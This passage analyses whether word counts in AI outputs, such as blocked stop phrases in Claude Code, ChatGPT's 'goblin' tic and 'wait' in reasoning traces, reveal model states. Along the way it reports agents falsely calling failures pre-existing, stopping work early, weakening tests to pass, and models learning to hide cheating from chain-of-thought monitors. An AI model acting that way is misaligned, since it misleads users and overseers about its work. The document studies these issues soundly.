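With 173 firings, q = 0.7 and c = 0.5 would give 242 early stops, while q = 0.5 and c = 0.9 would give 96. benvanik doesn't publish either share. He could estimate q in an afternoon by reading the blocked messages. Estimating c is harder because he would have to read a sample of the messages that the script let through.

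### The log of 173 firings

According to the report, the script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. The report's breakdowns don't match that total. The five categories sum to 149, which leaves 24 firings unexplained. The daily figures cover only some of the projects, so they should sum to at most 173, but they sum to 176.

These gaps are small next to a rise from zero, but they suggest that nobody checked the figures closely. The source of the figures is also unclear. The published script doesn't write a log, so someone may have counted the corrections in the session transcripts. The report gives "natural checkpoint" as an example of a blocked phrase, but it matches nothing in the published list, so an earlier version of the script may have produced some of the firings.

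The order in which the script checks phrases also skews the category counts. It checks ownership phrases first and stops at the first match. If the model calls a failure pre-existing and then asks whether to continue, the script counts the message only as ownership dodging. This inflates the count for ownership dodging, the largest category (73 firings), and lowers the count for permission-seeking (40).

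The most important claim is that there were no violations before 8 March. benvanik says he added every phrase after a specific incident, and the script couldn't record violations from before it existed. The zero is therefore evidence only if someone searched the older sessions for the same phrases. The report claims no violations "in the entire history" but doesn't describe such a search. The search would have been easy, because the report counts "simplest" and self-corrections in sessions from the same period.

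According to another table in the report, the user had to correct the model for ownership dodging 6 times before 8 March and 13 times after, so the behaviour did occur earlier, whatever words the model used for it. It may still have become more common, and the later count probably understates the increase, because by then the script was making many of these corrections itself. But that would be an increase from a few cases to many, rather than from none to ten a day.

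In the thread where bcherny answered the complaint, two users described Claude's earlier behavior without giving counts. One said that Claude had dismissed failures as pre-existing for a long time, even when its own code had caused them. The other remembered this happening less often with Opus 4.5, the previous model.

Even a proper search of the old sessions would favour benvanik's conclusion, because he chose the phrases from incidents during the bad period. Suppose the model stopped early just as often in February but used different words, such as "I'll leave it there". His list from March wouldn't contain those words, so the search would miss the early stops in February. To avoid this, he could have someone read a random sample of final messages from both periods, without knowing the dates, and mark the early stops.

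The timing doesn't fit the report's other measures either. The number of files read per edit fell sharply in mid-February, three weeks before the script first fired. If shallow thinking caused both the phrases and the drop in reads, some of the phrases should have appeared in late February. Either the phrases track something else, or the script recorded none then because it didn't exist yet.

The daily counts of firings are also hard to compare, because the report doesn't give the number of times the agent tried to stop each day. The counts range from 2 on 16 March to 43 on 18 March, and there are none from 9 to 13 March, but a peak may only mean that many sessions were running. Possible substitutes for the missing number give very different results. The user wrote about as many prompts in February as in March (5,608 and 5,701), but the report's cost table lists 80 times as many requests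 to the model in March.

benvanik recommends that Anthropic monitor the rate of such phrases across all users, as an early warning of falling quality. The company could at least supply the denominator. It would still need to know how q and c change whenever it releases a model or edits the system prompt.

### Pressure within a session

Goodhart's law doesn't explain most of the problems above, even though the script penalises phrases. Those problems would exist if the script only counted the phrases, because the phrases were never validated as a marker.

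Blocking does add some pressure, though, because the correction becomes part of the conversation and affects the model's later messages in that session. After the reply "Do not ask. Proceed." the model may keep working, as the user wants, or it may end its next turn with a question that isn't on the list. If it often did the second, the script would fire less while the model still stopped early, which is the causal variant of Goodhart's law on a small scale. The published figures can't show whether this happened, because they include only the phrases that the script caught.

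The correction could also make a phrase more common. It puts the word "pre-existing" into the conversation, and the word also appears in the user's rule against it in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that the agent reads at the start of every session. As with "simplest", these mentions make the word more likely to appear in the output, even if the model is saying that a failure is *not* pre-existing.

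None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to a given text. When a new session begins, the corrections are gone and the model has the same habits as before, but the user's list remains. Each time the model stops early using a phrase that isn't on the list, he can add it, so the count can rise even if the model's behavior hasn't changed. Daily counts are comparable only if someone runs the same version of the list over every day's messages.

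Unlike a script, training that penalises a word changes the model's weights, so the effect carries over to every later session and every user. If the model can avoid the penalty more easily by rewording than by behaving differently, training may make the rewording permanent. Researchers have found that models penalised for writing about cheating in their chain of thought can learn to stop mentioning it while continuing to cheat. It is similarly unclear whether training a model to express less distress would change its internal state or only its wording. A user who blocks "good stopping point" with a script can still find the phrase in the next session, but after training that penalised the phrase, the model would no longer write it and might still stop early.

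Users have since reported other phrases. One person on Hacker News said that Opus 4.6 had started to write "I've been burning too many tokens" and "this has taken too many turns", neither of which is on the list. Another user, whom Claude kept telling to go to bed, searched 80 of his sessions for the script's phrases and called the result interesting, but didn't publish it. These anecdotes come from people drawn to a thread about a decline, and several others there had noticed no change. A model with varied ways of stopping would produce new phrases anyway, so the reports don't show that the model was evading a script.

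### A useful tool with a poor hit rate

As a tool, the script doesn't have to measure anything inside the model. It only has to save more time than it wastes. Say that a correct block saves s minutes, a false one costs w minutes, and q is again the share of blocks that are correct. Blocking pays off when q·s is greater than (1 − q)·w, which means

q > w/(s + w)

Suppose an agent that stops early sits idle for 40 minutes before anyone notices, and a needless extra turn takes 2 minutes. Then blocking saves time overall if more than 2/42 of the blocks, or about 5%, are correct. At that rate, only about nine of the 173 firings would be real early stops. The firings would be nearly worthless as evidence about the model, but the script would still be worth running. This is a good defence of the script for someone who leaves many agents unattended, as benvanik did.

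The calculation assumes that a false block wastes only a little time, but whether that is true depends on the phrase. Blocking a request for permission usually does little harm, since the worst result is often one more round of work. But the pattern also matches "The next step deletes the old database. Shall I proceed?", and the script would reply "Do not ask. Proceed." benvanik wrote in the code comments that these patterns are for cases where "yes" is the only possible answer, but the script cannot distinguish those cases from others. Claude Code's own permission prompts may still catch the deletion, unless the user has relaxed them so that the agent can run unattended.

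If the script wrongly blocks an ownership phrase, the agent may rewrite working code to make an unrelated failure go away. It would make sense to set a higher standard for blocking these phrases than for blocking "want me to keep going".

### Checking the work instead of the wording

A Stop hook can also check the work itself. Anthropic's guide recommends giving the agent a check that passes or fails, such as a test suite, a build or a comparison of output with a known result. A hook can run the check whenever the agent tries to stop and block the stop until the check passes, though Claude Code ends the turn anyway after eight blocks in a row. The three earlier messages have different outcomes under a hook that runs the tests.

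| Final message | Phrase script | Hook that runs the tests |
|---|---|---|
| "Fixed the existing bug in the parser" (true) | Blocks | Lets the agent stop |
| "This test was already failing before my changes" (true) | Blocks and denies it | Blocks, without saying who caused the failure |
| "Three modules now compile. The other two are ready for you to look at" | Lets the agent stop | Blocks if the tests cover the other two modules |

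For the second message, the hook could compare the results with a test run from before the agent started and block only if there are new failures. A user who wants every failure fixed can skip that comparison. Either way, the decision no longer depends on how the model words its report, so a new model with a different style doesn't require a new list.

Tests are also proxies, and they miss whatever they don't cover. An agent that can't stop until the tests pass may weaken a test instead of repairing the code, so it helps to keep some tests where the agent can't edit them. For work that tests can't judge, Anthropic suggests having a second model review the result, but it warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, which is another source of false positives.

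A script can also check both wording and results. The Stop hook in vnmoorthy's *groundtruth* reacts when the agent claims to have finished, and lets the claim through only if the same turn contains some verification. This removes many of the false positives, because a true "done" passes if the agent ran a test in that turn, but the hook can still miss a claim in words it doesn't recognise.

The same combination could show how well benvanik's phrases work as markers. A hook could run the tests at every stop, note which listed phrases the final message contains, and always let the agent stop, so that no correction influences later messages. After a few hundred stops, he could compare how often the work was unfinished with and without each phrase. He might find that "good stopping point" is a reliable sign of unfinished work and "existing bug" is not. This would still only be evidence about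 unfinished work. To link the phrases to shallow thinking, he would also need to vary the reasoning effort.

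## Words that spread through training and prompts

Nobody outside Anthropic can say for certain why "simplest" became more common in Claude Code. The cause is much clearer for "goblin", which ChatGPT began to use in metaphors in late 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces this use to one reward in the model's training.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for the check to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, which may have been tiny, and it saw little reason for alarm at the time.

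The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI split them by personality, a setting that changes the system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality was meant to be a playful mentor who loves science. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The part of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI published calls for playful language but doesn't mention any creatures.

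OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. It compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The topic can't explain the difference, because the task was the same. The model learned to write "goblin" more often, but the word itself may not have raised the scores. The answers containing it may also have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI doesn't report replacing the word and scoring the answers again.

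The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI's explanation is that developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, so a tic in the examples becomes a stronger habit in the next model. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The training curves are good evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, but the search is weaker evidence for OpenAI's explanation, because it doesn't show how much of the rise came through those examples.

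Anyone who took "goblin" as a sign of a playful state could have mistaken the effect of the Nerdy reward for a change in that state. The model may also have become more playful, but counting how often it wrote "goblin" can't show whether it did.

Two out of three mentions of "goblin" came from the Nerdy personality, so a reply containing the word was likely to come from a user who had chosen that setting. After OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, the word no longer indicated this. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 and then rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality.

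OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore added a line to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the line, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the line, so two people using the same model in Codex can see quite different numbers of goblins. The habit is still in the weights, so a low count under the ban is weak evidence of how strong the habit is.

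### From "delve" to "load-bearing"

OpenAI could search its own rewards and training data, but researchers who wanted to know why ChatGPT wrote "delve" so often had much less evidence. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward looked for words that had become more common in scientific abstracts and that GPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did. They found 21, according to the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

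Juzek and Ward consider several possible causes for models' use of "delve": the model's algorithm, its training text, settings such as temperature, and feedback from human raters. None of these has anything to do with depth, though a reader might take the word as a sign of it. If raters slightly preferred "delve", their feedback would affect its use as the Nerdy reward affected the use of "goblin". Wu and colleagues write that comparisons between models make the rater explanation plausible, but a small study with human participants didn't settle it. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which investigates the same explanation with one of Meta's Llama models, says that earlier work had not produced conclusive evidence.

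Kobak and colleagues used the surplus of such words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Wu and colleagues caution that the estimate describes the whole collection and can't show how anyone wrote a particular abstract.

The signs of AI-written text also go out of date. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026) reports that em-dashes have become more frequent in medical preprints. But a study by the marketing company Graphite found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, uses 99% fewer em-dashes than Opus 5, according to Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite*.

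Among Claude's users, the best-known verbal tic of 2026 is "load-bearing", which was already in the title of the log analysis that Opus 4.6 wrote for benvanik. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) cites one user's count of 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Opus 4.6 and 12.0 in Opus 4.7. Jadhav admits that one person's count is weak evidence for a 24-fold increase, but considers the complaints consistent enough to be sure that use jumped. That is a little too strong, because people start to notice a word once a popular bug report has named it. Use probably did jump, but we don't know by how much, and Anthropic hasn't explained why.

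Jadhav gives an older example of a phrase used without its literal meaning. In July 2025, Claude Code asked a user whether it should delete some code. The user typed "Yes please", and the model replied "You're absolutely right!", although the user had made no claim. Anyone counting the phrase as a sign that the model thought the user was correct would have wrongly included this reply.

Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, describes a much larger dataset from a project by Louis Abraham, which sorts pull-request descriptions on GitHub (the notes that explain a proposed change to a program) into eight groups by vocabulary. One group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026. Gruber takes this to show how repetitive Claude is. But the project sorts descriptions only by their words, so the growth could also come from more programmers letting Claude write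 their descriptions, or from programmers picking up its vocabulary.

### The length limit of April 2026

A change to a system prompt can quickly change word counts. On 16 April 2026, the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added length limits to Claude Code's prompt because the new model was wordy. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail.

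A limit like this affects every word rate, and the direction depends on the denominator. Less text around each tool call lowers rates per 1,000 tool calls, but rates per 1,000 words can rise. Suppose one final reply in ten ends with "should I continue". If the average final reply shrinks from 250 words to 100, the rate rises from 0.4 to 1.0 uses per 1,000 words, even though the phrase still ends one reply in ten.

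The mix of words will also change, because a model that has to be brief will probably drop asides before file names. Remarks such as "oh wait" may disappear from the messages or move into the chain of thought, which the limit doesn't cover. On benvanik's reading, fewer of these self-corrections would mean the model was thinking better.

The limit seems to have made the model slightly worse. Several weeks of tests before the release found no problem. Anthropic later ran line-by-line tests with a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April and said that, together with other prompt changes, it had hurt coding quality.

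The size of the drop is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or the spread between runs. On a test of 500 tasks with a pass rate of 70%, two independent runs of the same model would typically differ by about 3 percentage points by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when both models got worse, but Anthropic also looked at several evaluations and reported the one where scores changed, which makes a chance result easier to find.

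If the drop is real, the limit on length changed both the wording and the quality of the work. An analyst who attributed every odd word count from those four days to style could therefore have missed a real decline. The text between tool calls may help the model, since it stays in the conversation and can serve as notes for later steps, but Anthropic doesn't say whether shortening it caused the drop.

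### Other prompt changes

The chat product's prompt changed on the same day. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that the earlier prompt included an instruction to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". The Opus 4.7 prompt drops that instruction and adds a request for focused, concise replies. Willison presumes that the new model no longer needed the ban. Someone who tracked "honestly" as a sign of candour across the two models would be comparing replies that differ in length and were written with the word banned in only one case.

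A larger change to Claude Code's system prompt followed. In July, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) announced that the company had removed over 80% of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Anthropic's first tests of the April length limit had also found no loss, so the July cut may still have had a small effect. Only the more advanced models got the shorter prompt, so two sessions on the same day can run under very different prompts.

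One of the rewritten rules covers comments in code. The old prompt instructed the model to write none by default, and never more than one short line. The new one instructs it to match the surrounding code's amount of commenting, naming and idiom. Word counts in the model's comments will now depend more on what the user's colleagues have already written.

### Control words

An analyst can often detect a style shift by also counting control words, which should resemble the marker in tone and frequency but have no supposed link to the state of interest. If their frequency rises with the marker's, a general change of style is the more likely explanation.

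In an invented example, an analyst uses the word "quick" as a sign of low effort in a coding agent. Colleagues read a sample of transcripts and judge that 25% of the turns show low effort. "Quick" appears 10 times per 10,000 words in those turns and 2 times per 10,000 in the others, so the overall rate is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.0. The developer then rewrites the system prompt to make the agent friendlier.

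| Word | Uses per 10,000 words before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "quick" (marker) | 4.0 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| "handy" (control) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| "tidy" (control) | 2.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| "neat" (control) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

With the old calibration, the new rate of "quick" gives an estimate that low effort has spread to (8.8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 85% of turns. But the controls have also roughly doubled. If the new prompt doubled the rate of "quick" in both kinds of turn, from 10 and 2 to 20 and 4, the estimate would be (8.8 − 4)/(20 − 4) = 30%.

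Even the small rise from 25% to 30% may be noise. The analyst counted 88 uses of "quick" in the 100,000 words after the change, but chance could easily have made that 70 or 106, which would give an estimate of 19% or 41%.

The correction assumes that the friendlier prompt affects "quick" the same way it affects the control words, and that low effort doesn't affect the controls. But a model that works carelessly might also write more casually. Low effort would then make the controls "handy" and "neat" more frequent too, and the correction would remove the change the analyst was looking for. Adding a different kind of control word, such as "because", helps show how broad the shift is.

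Controls also miss changes that affect only one word. "Tidy" would have stayed flat while the Nerdy reward was raising "goblin", and it probably would have stayed flat while the "simplest approach" line was raising "simplest". Flat controls therefore don't prove that a rise in the marker reflects the state. The analyst should choose the controls before looking at the new counts, because otherwise they could easily search a large vocabulary for three words that happened to double, or three that didn't.

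### Fixed prompts, version records and recalibration

Giving every model the same requests removes the changes in topic and phrasing that complicate ordinary logs. Graphite gave the models only summaries of 10,000 articles published before ChatGPT and had them write full articles from those. It found 13,000 expressions at least twice as common in the models' versions as in the originals, Punto Informatico reports. Opus 5.5 wrote "this matters" 116 times as often as people did. Greg Druck of Graphite says that developers remove the most obvious verbal tics but others take their place, so a list of markers or controls that suits one release may not suit the next.

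*Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments* describes an unplanned comparison within one coding session, in which the user switched from Fable to Opus 5 and changed nothing else. Fable had written 11 em-dashes in comments, while Opus 5 used double hyphens instead. The user and the project stayed the same, so neither can explain the difference. One session is little data, but the same pattern appeared across the user's other conversations.

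If a developer replaces a model and its system prompt on the same day, as Anthropic did on 16 April, fixed requests can't separate the effects of the two changes, so the analyst has to run both the old and new models with each prompt. Outsiders can do this through the developer's API, which lets programmers send requests directly to a model, as long as both models are still available and someone has kept the prompts. The results may not exactly match those from the finished product, which adds tools and other text.

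Keeping a record of the prompts takes little work. Willison had Claude Code turn Anthropic's published chat prompts into a dated history, where anyone can see which lines changed between two models. This record is incomplete because the published prompts leave out the descriptions of the model's tools, which also affect what it writes.

Recording the model's name isn't enough either. Wu and colleagues point out that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced the model behind its MiMo-V2.6-Pro service with one less prone to repetition and kept the name. They recommend recording the exact version and time of each request, the system prompt, the reasoning setting and the length of the replies.

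When any of these changes, the analyst has to recalibrate the marker on a fresh sample of turns. People should judge these turns without looking at the marker word. Until then, the correction from control words is a stopgap. Only a fresh sample combined with an independent check of the work itself could have shown how much of any change in the counts during the four days of the length limit was style and how much was a real decline.

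Developers are much better placed than outsiders to measure how prompt edits change a model's word use. Anthropic now promises to run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. If it also counted a few dozen marker and control words in those runs, it could publish how each edit shifted their frequency, and users could adjust the counts from their own logs.

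## "Wait" as a sign of deliberation

benvanik took "oh wait" in Claude Code's messages as a sign that the model had thought too little. When the word appears inside a chain of thought, researchers usually read it the opposite way, as a sign that the model has stopped to reconsider.

The reading of "wait" as a sign of deliberation spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its report on the model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The report also describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers, without first giving it examples of reasoning to imitate. During R1-Zero's training, "wait" and related words became several times more frequent, and DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-evaluate its own steps. DeepSeek had not rewarded the word itself, so it looked like a sign of a skill the model had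 discovered on its own.

Researchers have since tested separately whether reinforcement learning introduces the word "Wait", whether models write it in reaction to anything, and whether the text after it improves the answer.

### Which words to count

Later projects turned the idea into keyword lists, and the lists differ a lot. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects several. DeepSeek's list has ten words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, two open projects that train models much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, use five patterns and seven keywords. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses 17 words, and a list by Yu and colleagues has 35. The published word list of SELFDOUBT, a monitor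 that estimates uncertainty from hedging words, doesn't include "wait".

DeepSeek's list and the list of 17 share only five words: "wait", "but", "however", "check" and "verify". The list of 17 also includes "now", "any" and "other", which are common in all kinds of text. "But" is not much better as a sign of reflection, since a solution can include "but x must be positive" without revising an earlier step.

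The choice of word list can change the result. Kou and colleagues applied two of the lists to versions of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In a version trained like R1-Zero, words on DeepSeek's list became 1.9 times as frequent during reinforcement learning, while words on SimpleRL-Zoo's list became 5.6 times as frequent. In another version, which had learned from examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning began, the frequency of DeepSeek's words stayed at about 11.5 per 1,000 tokens, but that of SimpleRL-Zoo's words rose by 31%. An analyst would conclude that this second version had begun to reflect more only if they used SimpleRL-Zoo's list.

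A count of the words on a long list can also be largely a count of one word. In the version trained like R1-Zero, "wait" made up about 36% of the uses of DeepSeek's ten words at the start of training and 48% at the end, and it accounted for about 62% of the increase in their total use.

The measured rate also depends on the exact string counted. In the same version, the rate of "wait" in any form rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. But the model increasingly dropped the comma, as in "Wait no" or "Wait let me", and the share of uses written as "Wait," fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. A search for "Wait," alone would have found a rise from only 4.4 to 4.7.

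### Fewer reflective words in a physics model

In *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) take a drop in words like "wait" as a sign of less self-correction. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, on worked solutions that describe the physical system before calculating anything. Before fine-tuning, 309 of 500 responses contained "wait", "rethink", "verify" or a similar expression. Afterwards, only 5 did. They conclude that the original model appears to use tokens to correct earlier steps, whereas the fine-tuned model more often sets the problem up correctly and has less to correct.

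Shorter responses alone can't explain a drop this large. If reflective words occur at random, a fall from 61.8% of responses to 1.0% means the average response contains about 1/96 as many of them. But if the worked solutions rarely contain "wait", a model fine-tuned on them will rarely write it, however often it needs to correct itself. Counting the reflective words in the training examples would be an easy way to check this.

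The accuracy results are consistent with the fine-tuned model making fewer early mistakes, but also with it making just as many and no longer double-checking answers that were already correct. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell by 1.5 and 1.7 points on two sets of physics problems and rose by 2.5 on a third. The fine-tuned model did worse than the original with a limit of 512 tokens and better with a limit of 1,000, and the original roughly caught up when the limit was raised further. Zhang and colleagues write that the link between the change in reflection and the saving in tokens needs further investigation.

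### Where the word comes from

After pretraining on general text, some developers add mid-training, a stage with a more selective mix of data, which can include chains of thought from other models. The resulting model is called a base model. Developers can then fine-tune it on chains of thought, apply reinforcement learning, or do both. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, is called zero-RL.

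Kou and colleagues sampled solutions from 120 models and many intermediate versions to find out at which stage models start writing "wait". Most of the problems came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They counted every spelling of "wait" and treated the word as absent from a model that wrote it fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
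|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on chains of thought, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that has the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that has the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Unknown, because the base is unreleased | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

A model can become much better at mathematics while its count of "wait" stays at zero. The 18 zero-RL runs raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero's largest model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. Some of this improvement probably comes from learning to answer in the expected format, because the same base model scored 10.8%, 35.8% or 50.4% before training, depending on the prompt template. But even the run that started at 50.4% reached 83.8% without writing "wait".

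These models didn't replace "wait" with "hmm" or "hold on" either. In the team's own zero-RL runs, which started from Qwen2.5-Math, a base model for mathematics, when a sentence began with a possible revision marker, it was almost always "however". That word is on DeepSeek's list, so searching for the listed words would have detected some reflection in models that never write "wait".

The only exception among the 18 runs is General-Reasoner, trained from the base model Qwen3-4B. It writes "wait" between 0.14 and 0.37 times per 1,000 tokens, depending on the sampling, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The base model used the word once in 434,190 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model had already learned the word from synthetic text in its pretraining data, but they can't confirm it.

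OLMo-3 provides the most detailed history because its developers released versions from every stage of training. During pretraining, it wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, on data that included chains of thought, the rate was 4.03. This shows the stage at which the word became common, but not which documents were responsible. A panel of experts read 27 uses from each stage and judged 2 of those from pretraining and 15 of those from after mid-training to be reflective. Almost half of the later uses in the sample therefore had some other function.

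The fine-tuned models' wording closely follows the examples they learned from. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which learned from the answers of a later version of DeepSeek-R1, is the exception among them in how rarely it writes "wait". It tends to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps", and it writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens, below the 0.5 that the paper requires for this comparison. Someone comparing it with other fine-tuned models by this word alone would conclude that it hardly deliberates.

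Earlier work had found reflection in base models. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, reconsidered an earlier step in about 0.6% of cases on MATH-500, usually in words other than "wait". When they gave it the beginning of a solution by a fine-tuned version of the same model, cut off just before the word "wait", the base model went on to reflect in 18.6% of cases.

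Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the base model has a latent ability to reflect. But a base model continues text in the style it is given, and in this style "wait" is a likely next word at that point. The experiment shows that the model can predict the word without reinforcement learning, but not whether it can do the checking that should follow.

None of this settles what happened in R1-Zero, which is far larger than any model in these zero-RL runs (at most 32 billion parameters). Kou and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports an aha moment also report how often the base model already used the word.

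### How reinforcement learning changes the count

Reinforcement learning can make a model that already writes "wait" use the word much more often. In OLMo-3's zero-RL training, the rate rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the final model's rate to 76.5, while the base model's rate was 5.1. Many of the final model's uses at 0.6 may come from repetitive loops, since 29% of its solutions hit the length limit.

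How the reward works helps explain such a rise. When a solution earns a reward for its correct final answer, training makes every token in that solution more likely, including those that contributed nothing. If "wait" often comes before a useful check, training also reinforces it in parts of successful solutions where there was nothing to check.

However, the rate of "wait" doesn't always rise when a model is rewarded for correct answers. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own recipe, which also rewarded correct answers. After 400 steps, the rate had fallen to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas in the official run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. A variant of their recipe with a small penalty for drifting away from the base gave no clear result.

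In another experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions with sentences that open with the word. The model then wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't write it once in about 3.1 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

The word could have disappeared because training favoured shorter text of any kind. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's solutions had hit the 3,072-token limit and received no reward. The team therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The word disappeared again, and accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%.

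The added "wait" was probably little more than decoration, because it opened sentences in short solutions that were already correct. Its disappearance as the model got better at mathematics therefore probably doesn't mean that the model stopped deliberating, as an analyst who equated the word with deliberation would conclude. The experiment also doesn't show that training would remove "wait" from a model that uses it to catch mistakes.

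### A test with planted errors

The best evidence that "wait" carries information comes from a test in which Kou and colleagues controlled whether there was an error to notice. For each problem, they prepared the beginning of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both and recorded whether "wait" appeared within two sentences.

| OLMo-3, zero-RL version | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" without an error |
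|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

In both cases, the word is much more likely after an error, so the model is reacting to something. The team measures how well the word separates the two situations with a standard formula from the study of perception,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the rate after errors, F is the rate without errors, and z converts a rate into units of the normal distribution. A d′ of zero would mean that the word doesn't distinguish the two at all. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29 during training. A companion measure showed that the model had also become readier to write "wait" in general.

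The team had predicted the opposite, that the word would lose its connection to errors as it became more common. This was one of six predictions the team had registered in advance. Three were wrong, one test was inconclusive, and the team never tested the other two.

The word is still weak evidence of an error in any single step. After training, "wait" follows 73.7% of steps with an error and 25.4% of correct steps. If 10% of a model's steps contained an error, "wait" would follow about 30% of all steps (0.1 × 73.7% + 0.9 × 25.4%), and about three out of four of those steps would be correct.

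The two percentages in each row are a and b in the word-rate formula, and both changed during training. An analyst who applied the old values to the trained model would estimate that (0.30 − 0.199)/(0.471 − 0.199), or roughly 38%, of steps contain an error, when the true figure in this example is 10%.

These changes are specific to this training run. In the OLMo-3 versions that learned from examples before reinforcement learning, the link between errors and revision words changed much less. The test also covers only planted arithmetic errors, which may be easier to notice than a wrong approach to the whole problem. The team planned to check whether monitors that rely on such words become less precise during training, but didn't do so.

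### Difficulty and reasoning effort

If "wait" reflects deliberation, a model should probably write it more often on harder problems. The team's counts on other problem sets allow a rough check. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, AMC has problems from an American school competition, and AIME has problems from a harder round of that competition. The figures are uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens in finished solutions.

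| Model | GSM8K | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 Think (examples, then reinforcement learning) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (fine-tuned on R1's output) | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| OLMo-3 RL-Zero | 17.1 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

In the first two models, the rate of "wait" rises with problem difficulty, as a measure of deliberation should. In the zero-RL model, it is more than twice as high on grade-school problems as on the hardest ones. This model and OLMo-3 Think come from the same base model, so a high rate of "wait" can mean different things even in closely related models.

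One of the team's examples illustrates the extra uses. The OLMo-3 base and the final zero-RL model both solved the same problem, but the base wrote "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens and the final model wrote it 36 times in 2,764. The base used it to question results, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The final model also used it to restate values that were already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

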